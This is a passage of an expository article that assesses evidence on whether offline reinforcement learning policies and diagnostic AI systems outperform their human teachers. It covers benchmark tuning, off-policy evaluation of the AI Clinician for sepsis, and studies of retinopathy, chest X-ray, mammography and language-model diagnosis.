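The best method varies so much from task to task that results on a small benchmark can easily be misleading about which is best overall. Omi and colleagues drew thousands of random subsets of their 57 movement datasets and checked which method won on each. With 12 datasets, as many as the original Decision Transformer paper used for movement tasks, the winning method differed from the overall winner 24% of the time. With 20 datasets, it differed 15% of the time. By searching the subsets, they could find benchmarks on which ACT, the Decision Transformer or an older value-based method came out clearly ahead.

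### Trial runs that papers did not count

All these methods have settings that developers must choose, such as how strongly to penalise departures from the data. The natural way to choose is to train many policies, run each one and keep the best, but running policies in the target environment is exactly what offline learning is supposed to avoid. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, found that earlier papers frequently relied on extensive trial runs of this kind without documenting them. They distinguish four procedures that researchers had lumped together:

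- Zero-shot learning trains one policy and puts it to work with no trial runs.
- Selection before deployment trains several policies and uses a limited number of trial runs to choose one.
- Selection after deployment puts one of several policies to work and switches between them according to how they perform.
- Offline-to-online learning keeps training the policy on new experience.

Many papers reported their results as zero-shot even though the policy had been selected through trials before deployment. The number of trials varied from paper to paper and was usually not stated.

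Jackson and colleagues then measured how methods compare when trials are limited. For each method and dataset, they trained 20 policies with settings drawn from the ranges in the original papers. They repeatedly took eight of these at random and used a selection algorithm to choose which one to run in each episode, balancing promising policies against ones that had hardly been tried. After each episode they recorded the true average return of the policy the algorithm ranked highest. No method was best on every dataset, but ReBRAC, a descendant of TD3+BC, led for at least some number of trials on five of the nine, and implicit Q-learning did so on four. Three methods that learn a simulator of the environment failed to beat plain cloning on any dataset outside the running and hopping tasks, the only kind their inventors had tested them on.

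More trials sometimes led to a worse choice of policy. On a hopping task, Jackson and colleagues traced this to "distractor policies", which have a lower average return than the best policies but occasionally exceed the highest return those policies ever get. Suppose one policy always earns 80, and five erratic ones each earn 100 half the time and 40 otherwise, for an average of 70. If a developer runs each policy once, there is a 97% chance that at least one erratic policy will earn 100 and look like the best. With only one erratic policy, the chance is 50%, so trying more candidates with one episode each makes the error more likely. Running the same policies repeatedly would eventually show that the erratic ones have lower averages.

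Whether reinforcement learning appears to beat imitation can also depend on how many policies researchers can test. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021) reanalysed published results and found that conservative Q-learning was far ahead when researchers could test every candidate policy, but behaviour cloning was best when they could test no more than four.

The JumpStart scores also depend on trial runs, as Omi and colleagues openly acknowledge. Testing about 200 settings for 100 episodes each could take a method 20,000 episodes on a single dataset. To measure the effect of this tuning, they compared six methods on 25 datasets. The average of the middle half of the scores was 0.93 with full tuning, 0.70 with settings that had worked well on other tasks, and 0.47 with a software library's default settings.

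Developers may be able to avoid some trial runs in the real environment. In *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025) choose settings without any such runs, by testing candidate policies in models of the environment learned from the records. They report results comparable to or better than those from the trial-based selection of Jackson and colleagues.

### What running the policy settles

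Hidden tuning and small benchmarks make it hard to say which method is best and how much effort it takes to get a good policy from it. They cast much less doubt on the claim that a policy can improve on its data, because a simulator supplies true returns. If a policy balances the pole eleven times as well as its demonstrator, the improvement is real even if the developers tried 200 settings to find it. Selecting the best of many settings can inflate its score through luck, but running the chosen policy on new episodes corrects for that. When Omi and colleagues retrained strong settings from scratch, the overall scores hardly changed.

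Offline learning has produced similar improvements on real robots. *Q-VGM* (2026) trained a two-armed robot on ten demonstrations each of handing over a microphone, picking up a cup and lifting a pot. The resulting policy made 100 attempts at each task, and an offline method learned a new policy from the recordings. In 20 test runs per task, the original policy succeeded in 40 of the 60 runs and the new one in 59. The improvement is large, and success did not depend on anyone's opinion of the robot's style. But the demonstrator it surpassed was the robot's own earlier policy, and the test did not measure how often the human demonstrators would have succeeded.

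Researchers could make that comparison fairly easily in a simulator. They could have each demonstrator make enough attempts to estimate their average score, pick the demonstrator with the best average, and then have that person and the policy perform the same task from new starting positions. This requires being able to run the policy safely. In a hospital, researchers would first have to estimate the policy's return from records of what doctors did.

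## Can a treatment policy be shown to beat doctors without trying it on patients?

Because doctors cannot let an untested program set drug doses to see how many patients survive, researchers use the records of patients whom doctors treated to estimate how well the program's policy would have done, a method called off-policy evaluation. The best-known attempt concerns sepsis, a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Treatment includes intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels. Doctors disagree about how much of each a patient needs, so similar patients receive different doses, and a program can compare the results.

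### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) described a program that learned to choose these doses by offline reinforcement learning. It trained on 80% of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. The researchers divided up to 72 hours of each patient's records into four-hour steps and sorted the steps into 750 groups of similar cases, using 48 variables such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. These groups were the program's states, and in each state it could choose among 25 actions, which combined five levels of fluid with five of vasopressor.

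The program received a reward of 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with no intermediate rewards. Each step of delay reduced the reward's value by 1%. The researchers counted how often each action led from one state to another, leaving out transitions that occurred fewer than five times. They then solved for the most valuable action in each state, using the same kind of equation used to find the short route for Ann and Ben.

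The evidence that this policy was better than the doctors' came from 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. The estimated value, or average reward, was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doctors gave doses close to those the program recommended. On average, the program recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it would have given patients vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%.

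A rough conversion shows how large the claimed improvement was. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, relate a policy's value to its death rate *m*. With a reward of ±100 after *T* steps and a discount factor γ per step,

value ≈ 100 γ*ᵀ* (1 − 2*m*).

For the AI Clinician, γ was 0.99 and a typical patient's record had about 14 steps. The doctors' 56.9 then corresponds to a death rate of about 17%, close to the 16.4% who died in hospital, and the program's 84.5 corresponds to between 1% and 2%. Komorowski and colleagues noted that attempts to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years. A policy that prevented about nine deaths in ten would therefore be astonishing, and the estimate is more likely to have been wrong.

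### Letting a few patients stand in for the rest

The estimate came from importance sampling, which gives more weight to past patients whose treatment resembled what the new policy would have chosen. If patient *n* had the total reward *R*ₙ, the estimated value of the new policy is

*V* = (1/*N*) Σₙ *w*ₙ*R*ₙ, with *w*ₙ = Πₜ π(*a*ₜ|*s*ₜ) / β(*a*ₜ|*s*ₜ).

Here *N* is the number of patients, and *a*ₜ is the treatment the patient received in state *s*ₜ at step *t*. The new policy would choose that treatment with probability π, and doctors choose it with probability β. The weight *w*ₙ is the product of the ratios π/β over all of a patient's steps. If doctors give a treatment to one patient in four and the new policy would give it to everyone, each patient who received it counts four times.

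Suppose a policy always recommends one particular dose, and doctors choose that dose half the time at each of ten steps. Only about 10 of 10,000 patients will receive the recommended dose throughout, because 0.5¹⁰ is 1/1,024. Each of those ten has a weight of 1,024, and everyone else has a weight of zero. Even if 20% of patients die under either the policy or the doctors, there is a 38% chance that at most one of the ten died, which would make the policy appear to cut the death rate by at least half.

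The number of matching patients also varies by chance. If 13 patients match and all survive, each with a reward of 100, the formula gives 133, although no policy can score above 100. Weighted importance sampling, which the AI Clinician's developers used, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by *N*. This keeps the estimate within the possible range but introduces a bias that disappears only with enough data.

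The developers also softened their policy for the evaluation, so that it followed its own recommendation 99% of the time and spread the remaining 1% over the other actions. A single disagreement then no longer reduces a patient's weight to zero, but the effect is limited. In the ten-step example, the patients who match throughout would still carry about 0.99¹⁰, or 90%, of the total weight on average.

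To measure how few patients count in practice, Gottesman and colleagues trained a similar program, also with 750 states and 25 actions, and tested it on 3,855 patients with sepsis. On average, only 25 of them had received the recommended treatment at every step. Those 25 had unusually short stays of 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for patients overall. Even a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients. Without the weighted correction, the estimates were wrong by many orders of magnitude.

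So few patients can also make an estimate look more certain than it is. The AI Clinician's developers measured uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the same patients and recalculating the result. If all ten matching patients in the example survived, every matching patient in every new sample would also be a survivor, and the estimate would hardly vary. Yet ten survivals out of ten are compatible with a true death rate of up to 26%. This may be why the AI Clinician's estimate was near the maximum and also had a narrow spread, with the middle half of its bootstrap results between 84.3 and 87.7.

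Policies that stay close to normal practice are much easier to evaluate. If doctors matched the recommendation 90% of the time in the example, about 3,500 patients would receive the recommended treatment throughout. Gottesman and colleagues therefore advise researchers to look for modest changes to what doctors already do. They say a realistic aim is to help clinicians "mimic the best doctors at their best moments". That would still beat the average doctor, which is the only comparison the 56.9 provides.

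### Reasons that never reached the record

Data from more patients would reduce the effect of luck, but would not correct for doctors' unrecorded reasons for choosing a treatment. For example, 1,000 patients might look identical in the records even though half are sicker in a way that a doctor can see at the bedside, perhaps from a change in skin colour. A drug reduces the death rate from 40% to 30% among the sicker patients and from 10% to 5% among the others. Doctors give it to 80% of the sicker patients and 20% of the others.

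| | Patients | Deaths | Death rate in the records | True rate if everyone were treated this way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 500 | 125 | 25% | 17.5% |
| No drug | 500 | 80 | 16% | 25% |

The drug helps everyone, but it looks harmful in the records because doctors gave it mostly to patients who were more likely to die. Importance sampling repeats the error. The patients look identical in the records and doctors treated half of them, so treated and untreated patients all get a weight of 2. The method then scores a policy of never giving the drug as better, and adding a million more patients would only make this wrong result look more certain. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can confirm that the records include every factor that affected both treatment and survival, so researchers have to rely on clinicians' knowledge of what influences treatment.

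The doctors' probabilities, β, are also unknown. Doctors do not record how likely they were to choose another dose, so researchers estimate β from how often doctors chose each dose for similar patients. Small errors in the estimate multiply over many steps. If the true probability is 50% and the estimate is 45% at each of ten steps, the patient's weight comes out nearly three times too large. The AI Clinician's developers checked their result by estimating the doctors' policy in 500 different ways. In 66.4% of these checks, the lower confidence limit for the program was above the upper limit for the doctors, and in the rest the evidence did not clearly separate them.

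Grouping patients into states can also discard information that the records contain. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups and repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14%. Policies that disagree this often cannot all be choosing the best treatment.

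### How withholding treatment can score well

Gottesman and colleagues noticed that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat nearly all such patients aggressively, and many die anyway, so the program learns that aggressive treatment often ends in death. It has almost no examples of very sick patients who went untreated, so it has little evidence that withholding treatment is worse. The same overestimation of rarely tried actions affects offline learning in simulators, but there a trial run would expose it.

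Importance sampling can miss the mistake. In one of the weighted estimates by Gottesman and colleagues, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors seemed to outperform both the doctors and the learned policy. Only patients who had received neither counted towards its score, and they were mostly less sick. In theory, a very sick patient who went untreated would receive an enormous weight and represent all the other very sick patients, but the data may not contain any such patient.

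The AI Clinician had some protection against this because its developers excluded rarely observed transitions. In 513 of its 750 states, doctors took the recommended action more than 5% of the time. But if doctors make each of two choices 5% of the time, and the choices are independent, only one patient in 400 will receive both in a row.

The finding that patients did best when their doses matched the recommendations has a similar weakness. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses for their own learned policy and got the same U-shaped curve, where mortality was lowest at a gap of zero. A policy that chose doses at random and one that never treated anyone also produced U-shaped curves, and for vasopressors these were indistinguishable from the learned policy's. The sickest patients receive the largest doses, so if a policy recommends small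 doses, the patients whose doses differ most from its recommendations will die most often, whether or not the policy is any good.

### A guarantee with conditions

What researchers would like to be able to say is that a new policy is better than the doctors', with at most a 5% chance of being wrong. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, made that into a formal guarantee. The user chooses a minimum acceptable value *V*₀, which could be the doctors' average, and an error rate δ. The method then ensures that

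P(it returns a policy whose true value is below *V*₀) ≤ δ.

The method sets aside four-fifths of the records and uses the rest to search for one promising policy. It then uses the reserved records to calculate a lower confidence limit for that policy's value. If the limit is at least *V*₀, the method returns the policy. Otherwise it reports that it has found no solution. It tests only one policy on the reserved records because each additional test adds another chance of accepting a bad policy by luck. If a researcher tested two policies at δ = 5% and accepted either one that passed, the chance of an error could be as high as 10%. For the same reason, the guarantee weakens when the method runs repeatedly on new data. Over *k* rounds, the chance of returning at least one bad policy can reach *k*δ. Thomas (2017) clarified this in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* after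 a reader spotted a mistake in the original bound.

Thomas and colleagues offer three ways to calculate the limit. The strictest makes no assumption about how the weighted rewards are distributed, but needs the most data. In a simulated task of driving an underpowered car up a hill, it found an improvement using 900 recorded attempts. Bootstrapping found one with as few as 50, but its guarantee is only approximate. In all their experiments, the methods wrongly approved a policy less than 0.6% of the time.

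In the sepsis example with ten matching patients, the strictest limit would be useless. If the policy's value is measured from 0, where everyone dies, to 1, where everyone lives, the lower limit at δ = 5% would be below 0 even if all ten patients survived. A policy that departs this far from normal practice over ten steps would need far more than 10,000 patients for a strict guarantee.

The guarantee also assumes that researchers know how likely the old policy was to choose each action, and that future cases will resemble past ones. An advertising system, one of the applications Thomas and colleagues tested, can record the probability of showing each advertisement, but a hospital cannot record the probability that a doctor will choose each treatment. Medical practice and the mix of patients also change over the years, and the Boston records ran from 2001 to 2012.

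The AI Clinician's developers followed part of this approach. They built 500 versions of the program and kept the one with the highest lower confidence limit on the Boston patients they had held back. If all 500 had been exactly as good as the doctors, about 25 of those limits would be expected to exceed the true value by chance. The developers also tested the chosen version on records from other hospitals, which was a sound precaution against such luck but could not remove errors that both sets of records shared, such as missing reasons for treatment.

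### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Gottesman and colleagues published their warnings a few months before the AI Clinician appeared, and their co-authors included three of its developers. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) were more hostile in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They built their own version of the program and examined its recommendations for individual patients. In most of their runs, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors. They also objected that the AI Clinician would give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure, and argued that nearly two-thirds of the patients did not need the program's help because they had received no vasopressors.

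The developers replied with two fair objections in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). First, Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs, so their results could not show whether the original work was reproducible. Second, they had presented one patient's treatment in detail, but a single case proves little about a policy for thousands.

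They also rejected the argument about patients who had received no vasopressors, because it assumes the doctors' decisions were correct. If doctors start the drugs too late, a better policy would give them to more patients. The reply cites a randomised trial in which early use of a vasopressor improved control of shock. The trial makes the recommendation plausible, but it did not test the doses the program would choose.

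Komorowski and colleagues explained that the estimate for the no-drug policy is based only on the healthiest patients, so it cannot be compared with the estimates for the doctors or the program. They argued that the program did not benefit from the same bias, because it recommended more vasopressors than the doctors gave. But a policy's score can depend on a few unrepresentative patients even if the policy recommends plenty of drugs. Counting the patients who received most of the weight in the program's estimate, and comparing their condition with everyone else's, would address the concern more directly.

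In their reply, the developers agreed that four-hour steps were coarse and acknowledged a flaw in their comparison of actual and recommended doses. They had averaged the gap over a patient's stay, so someone who received a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little would count as a perfect match. They wrote that the program was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and might have learned some incorrect decisions. Imperial College London's own announcement, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* by Wighton, had described it as a system found to predict the best treatment strategy.

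### Errors that the test data share

Four-hour steps can create an error that better statistics would not fix. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is dangerously low at 8:00, a doctor starts a vasopressor at 8:30, and the pressure is normal from 9:00 until noon. If researchers average the pressure from 8:00 to noon and pair it with the dose given in that period, the record shows a doctor giving a vasopressor to a patient with nearly normal pressure. The program then learns from patient data that already include the drug's effect, which it would not have when choosing a dose at 8:00.

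Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, call this look-ahead bias and warn that it is a significant risk when researchers summarise measurements and treatments over the same period. Test data prepared in the same way can hide the error, because the program also receives information from the future during evaluation. Testing on separate patients, or even separate hospitals, offers no protection if researchers process those records identically.

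Pairing each treatment with measurements from the previous period, the obvious remedy, can reverse cause and effect. Frost and colleagues examined intensive care patients receiving insulin. Staff often measured a patient's glucose and changed the insulin rate soon afterwards. In more than 70% of these cases, the measurement and the change fell within the same period, even with periods of only an hour. A program would then match an increase in insulin to the earlier, lower glucose, and treat the spike that prompted the increase as its result. Averaging also hid episodes of dangerously high or low glucose.

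To measure how much harm this does, Frost and colleagues ran a trial on 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, using a simulator that US regulators accept in place of some animal studies. A trained program acted as the clinician and made decisions at irregular intervals. The researchers trained some policies on its unprocessed records and others on records converted to regular time steps, then ran them all on the virtual patients.

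Two reinforcement learning methods, implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning, clearly outperformed the simulated clinician when they learned from the unprocessed records. When the records were processed into four-hour steps, every policy did worse than the clinician, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the unprocessed records. Yet an off-policy evaluation on the same processed records predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times higher than the policies achieved. That evaluation used a model trained to predict returns instead of importance sampling, but the model also learned only from the distorted records.

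The size of the effect may be different in hospitals, because the simulated clinician acted at random intervals, whereas real doctors usually act sooner when a patient gets worse. Still, the trial shows that a policy can look much better than its teacher when evaluated on past records and turn out worse in use. The problem could be widespread, since 43 of the 50 medical studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed had converted their data to regular time steps. Shorter steps may help. Sun's *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* found that policies with steps of one or two hours performed best overall, though that comparison also relied on past records.

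### What has happened at the bedside

Imperial College London registered two studies of the AI Clinician in hospitals, and neither could show that it saves lives. The first, XP1 (NCT05287477), is registered as *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*. The investigators ran the program on batches of recent patients' data and showed the results to off-duty intensive care doctors, so its advice could not affect anyone's treatment. A registry summary, *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations*, lists 15 planned participants.

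In the second study, *AI Clinician XP2* (NCT05748301), Imperial College London planned to run the program in real time beside patients in four intensive care units. The study was to include 64 participants, counting both doctors and patients, and to test whether the system was practical before a large randomised trial. Imperial last updated the registry entry in February 2023, when it expected to finish the study that June, and the study's status is now listed as unknown. No results from a randomised trial of the AI Clinician are known.

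Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of similar systems, published between 2016 and 2026. Only three tested their policies prospectively on people, including one for insulin dosing. Of the rest, 45 relied entirely on past records and two used simulators.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to a randomised test for sepsis, which involved doctors but no patients. It studied a different program, which recommends the treatment with the lowest predicted risk of death among similar past patients. The program scored 2.97 points above the doctors (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61) when evaluated by weighted importance sampling on data from 6,928 patients. But in complex cases, where patients had abnormal results in several organ systems, it scored 2.98 points below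 the doctors. The interval for that figure included zero, so the program may not have been worse than the doctors in complex cases, but it did significantly worse there than in other cases.

The researchers then gave 228 critical care physicians up to six complex written cases, and five sepsis experts rated the possible treatments. Without advice, the physicians chose a treatment rated as optimal 47.1% of the time. If they had always followed the program's top recommendation, they would have done so 31.8% of the time. Because the experts' ratings were the standard, a recommendation better than the experts' own would have counted as a mistake. Still, both the ratings and the patient records suggested that the program was weak in complex cases.

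Physicians who saw the program's single recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, more often than unaided physicians, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the recommendation was poor, they often changed it to a better treatment close to it. Advice can therefore help doctors even when the policy behind it is worse than they are. A randomised trial in which doctors were free to adapt the AI Clinician's advice could show that the advice saves lives, but not that the program chooses doses better than doctors do.

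## Have diagnostic systems trained by doctors surpassed doctors?

Diagnosis is easier to test than treatment, because researchers can show a system old scans or case notes without putting patients at risk. They can then compare its diagnoses with an answer key, though some keys are much more reliable than others.

One doctor's reading is the weakest answer key for grading a diagnostic system. A majority vote of several doctors is better, but it keeps any mistake that most of them make. Doctors who discuss a case until they agree can do better than a vote, because one who has spotted a lesion can point it out to two who missed it. They still rely on the same image, though, and it may not show the disease. A biopsy or a few years of follow-up provides evidence from outside the image, but doctors mainly biopsy patients they already suspect have the disease, and a slow disease may not surface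 before the follow-up ends.

The strongest evidence comes from randomised trials that measure patient outcomes, because nobody has to decide whether each diagnosis was right. As with the AI Clinician, though, such trials usually test doctors using the system rather than the system alone.

### Votes and panels in diabetic eye disease

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, measured how much the choice of reference grades matters for diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause vision loss. Three retina specialists separately graded 1,813 photographs on a five-step scale, then discussed every image they disagreed on until they reached a consensus. Three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs separately. Google's system had learned from more than 1.6 million images graded by ophthalmologists and screening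 staff, and its developers had used another 3,737 images with consensus grades to choose its settings.

The table scores everyone against the specialists' final consensus, which found moderate or worse disease in 210 of the photographs.

| Reader | Diseased eyes caught | Other eyes cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Retina specialists, separately | 74.4% to 82.1% | 99.1% to 99.3% |
| Retina specialists, majority vote | 88.1% | 99.4% |
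| Ophthalmologists, separately | 74.9% to 76.4% | 97.5% to 99.1% |
| Ophthalmologists, majority vote | 83.8% | 98.1% |
| Google's system | 97.1% | 92.3% |

Working alone, each specialist missed about a fifth to a quarter of the 210 cases that all three later agreed on, and their vote still missed 25. If that vote had been the answer key, a system that matched the panel's final grades exactly would have been scored as raising 25 false alarms, on cases the panel judged to be real, and as missing 10 cases that the panel rejected after discussion.

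Switching the answer key from the specialists' vote to their consensus also changed how much the software appeared to improve. Krause and colleagues measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that a system scores a randomly chosen diseased eye higher than a randomly chosen healthier one. An earlier version of the system got 0.952 against the vote and 0.942 against the consensus, while the improved version got 0.986 against both. Using the vote as the key therefore understated the improvement by about a quarter.

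The improved system caught more disease than any of the doctors, but it raised 123 false alarms, while the ophthalmologists' vote raised 31. Its developers had made it sensitive because it was meant for screening, and a different setting would have missed more disease but raised fewer false alarms. Considering both kinds of error, Krause and colleagues judged it roughly on par with individual ophthalmologists and retina specialists. This comparison may slightly favour the specialists, because they were graded against a consensus they had helped to write. The consensus was also limited in detecting swelling at the centre of the retina. Diagnosing this swelling generally requires three-dimensional imaging, so the panel had to rely on fatty deposits visible in the photographs as a sign of it.

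### CheXNet and the average radiologist

*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017), from Stanford, made the bolder claim that a neural network could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists". The network was trained on images from a public collection of 112,120 X-rays. Software, rather than radiologists, had labelled these images by searching radiologists' written reports for the names of 14 conditions. In training, an image counted as showing pneumonia if the software had found pneumonia in its report. The network's teachers were therefore the radiologists who wrote the reports, and the software added errors when it extracted the labels.

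For the test, four Stanford radiologists read 420 X-rays. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored each radiologist against the other three and against CheXNet, one at a time, and averaged the four F1 scores. They scored CheXNet against each radiologist in the same way. The study had no biopsy, laboratory result or agreed verdict to use as an answer key. CheXNet got 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.005 to 0.084.

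This puts the study on the lowest rung, where single readers' labels are the answer key. An average F1 below 0.4 means that the radiologists often disagreed about which patients had pneumonia, and the test could not show who was right. Simulations by Richie and colleagues showed that a model can agree with people more than they agree with each other simply by being more consistent. CheXNet might have been better than the radiologists at finding pneumonia, or just closer to the middle of their opinions.

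CheXNet also beat the radiologists only on average. The best of the four scored 0.442, slightly above the network. Their average depends a lot on who took part, so the network's lead of 0.05 might have disappeared with four other radiologists. The confidence interval does not account for this, because Rajpurkar and colleagues calculated it by resampling the X-rays and not the radiologists.

The radiologists also had less information than usual. They saw only the frontal view, although up to 15% of accurate diagnoses require a side view, and they were told nothing about the patients. Rajpurkar and colleagues acknowledge both limits and expect the missing side view to make their estimate of performance conservative. That is reasonable for each reader's absolute score, but it doesn't settle how the radiologists compare with CheXNet. A cough and fever can lead a radiologist to diagnose a vague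 shadow as pneumonia. Radiologists are used to knowing about such symptoms, while CheXNet, which had the same information in the test, had never learned to use anything else.

### Breast screening, from old mammograms to a trial

Claims about breast screening started with stronger evidence, because a biopsy can confirm cancer. In 2020 a team led by Google researchers compared its system with the doctors who had originally read a large set of British and American mammograms, and reported fewer missed cancers and fewer false alarms. The comparison favoured the original readers in one respect, because they had decided which women had biopsies. If the system flagged a tumour they had missed, it got credit only if someone found the cancer later. But nobody acted on the system's warnings, so the comparison could not show how screening would change if doctors used it.

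A Swedish randomised trial called MASAI has since tested that. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported its main results. In one half of the trial, two radiologists read every mammogram, as in standard screening. In the other half, according to Lund University, AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. MASAI therefore compared radiologists supported by AI with pairs of radiologists working without it, and did not test AI alone.

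The main outcome was interval cancer, which is cancer found after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. According to HealthDay (2026), 105,934 women took part, with 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group without AI. *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* (Kohli, 2026) summarises earlier results, in which screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group and radiologists had 44% less reading work. Screening caught 73.8% of the cancers in the group without AI. According to epocrates, it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

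These figures are enough to work out the rest of the table.

| Per 1,000 women | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening (calculated) | about 6.4 | about 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers caught at screening | about 80% (calculated) | 73.8% |

Screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but prevented only about 0.2 interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have surfaced within two years. Finding some of them early may save lives, but others may have been growing too slowly to ever cause harm. ecancer reports that women in the AI group were less likely to be diagnosed with an aggressive or advanced cancer in the following two years, which suggests that finding at least some of the extra cancers was useful.

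News reports described the result as a 12% reduction in later cancers. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and a gap of 11 could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that AI support was not worse than double reading, and it did. The higher share of cancers caught with AI is statistically stronger evidence of an improvement (p = 0.031). Double reading is also a demanding comparison, because a pair of radiologists is harder to beat than either of them alone. But the AI results came from radiologists and software working together, and nobody knows how the software would have done alone.

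### Language models and written cases

Language models learned medicine from text written by many doctors and scientists, so the doctors they are compared with in studies rarely taught them directly. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) made one of the strongest claims for these models in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. They tested OpenAI's o1-preview, with some tests of the later o1, and concluded that it was superhuman at general medical diagnosis and at planning care. *Science* published the final version as *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026). The title and abstract no longer included the word "superhuman", although the results had hardly changed. Newer models have since replaced both models.

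The study includes several experiments, with very different keys.

| Cases | What the graders used as a key | Model | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 teaching cases in four stages | A scale for how well a doctor writes up their reasoning | Perfect on 78 of 80 | Senior doctors perfect on 28 of 80 |
| 5 cases on managing patients | A marking scheme from 25 experts | 89% | 34%, or 41% with GPT-4 |
| 6 diagnostic cases | A marking scheme from an earlier study | 97% | 74%, or 76% with GPT-4 |
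| 76 emergency patients, at arrival | The final diagnosis in the full medical record | 67% | 55% and 50% |

In another experiment, the model listed possible diagnoses for 143 difficult cases published by the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The list included the correct diagnosis 78% of the time. The model did about as well on cases published after its training data ended, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers. On a subset of 101 of the 143 cases, it also scored higher than doctors had in an earlier study.

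In both the management cases and the six diagnostic cases, the doctors could use the internet and medical reference works, so their low scores are not due to a ban on looking things up. But Brodeur and colleagues took the doctors' scores from earlier experiments and graded only the model's answers, so the graders did not compare the two blind. The diagnostic comparison also had only six cases. The model's estimated lead on them was 20 points, with a confidence interval from slightly below zero to 41 points.

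The model's lead in the management cases was much larger, at 55 points. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter responding to the study, argues that this gap cannot be cleanly attributed to the model being better than physicians. For instance, if a marking scheme gives points for each relevant item, a model that lists everything has an advantage over a doctor who leaves out what seems obvious.

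### Real emergency patients

The emergency experiment is the most realistic of the set. Brodeur and colleagues drew the cases at random from patients admitted through a Boston hospital's emergency department. At three points in each patient's stay, they gave o1 and two specialists in internal medicine the same records and asked for up to five possible diagnoses. Two other doctors read each patient's entire record, including later visits, and agreed on the final diagnosis. They then graded the lists without being told who had written them. One grader said they could not tell the source of 84% of the lists, and the other said the same of 94%.

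Counted in patients, the results look like this:

| Correct or very close diagnosis, out of 76 | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 51 | 42 | 38 |
| After seeing the emergency doctor | 55 | 47 | 40 |
| On admission to a ward | 62 | 60 | 53 |

The model beat both individual doctors at every stage, but its lead over the better doctor shrank from nine patients to two. The answer key is better than one reader's opinion because it draws on later tests and visits. It still depends on judgment, and the two graders initially gave the same score to only 54% of the lists.

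In *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* (Panthagani, 2026), a doctor training in emergency medicine objects to headlines saying that the model had beaten emergency doctors, because none took part. The internal medicine specialists who did take part performed relatively badly at the two stages that emergency doctors usually handle, and better at admission, which is part of their own work. She also points out that emergency doctors mainly want to rule out whatever could kill the patient, rather than guess the final diagnosis, so a good list of possible diagnoses for chest pain might put a heart attack ahead of the more likely heartburn. And the model worked from notes that hospital staff had made by questioning and examining the patient.

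Brodeur and colleagues accept much of this. They call the experiment a proof of concept and say that emergency decisions often centre on urgency and immediate care instead of diagnostic accuracy. Panthagani suggests counting missed deadly conditions. In the teaching cases, the researchers did measure how many "can't-miss" diagnoses were on the list, and o1-preview was not significantly better than the physicians.

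The experiment answers one earlier doubt, that language models might succeed only on tidy cases written for teaching. In *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026), Adam Rodman, one of the senior researchers, says that the models' performance "holds with real clinical data", but that this does not mean using them improves care. The average also doesn't show which patients the model fails. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, notes that its errors could be concentrated among older people or those who don't speak English.

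### Were the doctors handicapped?

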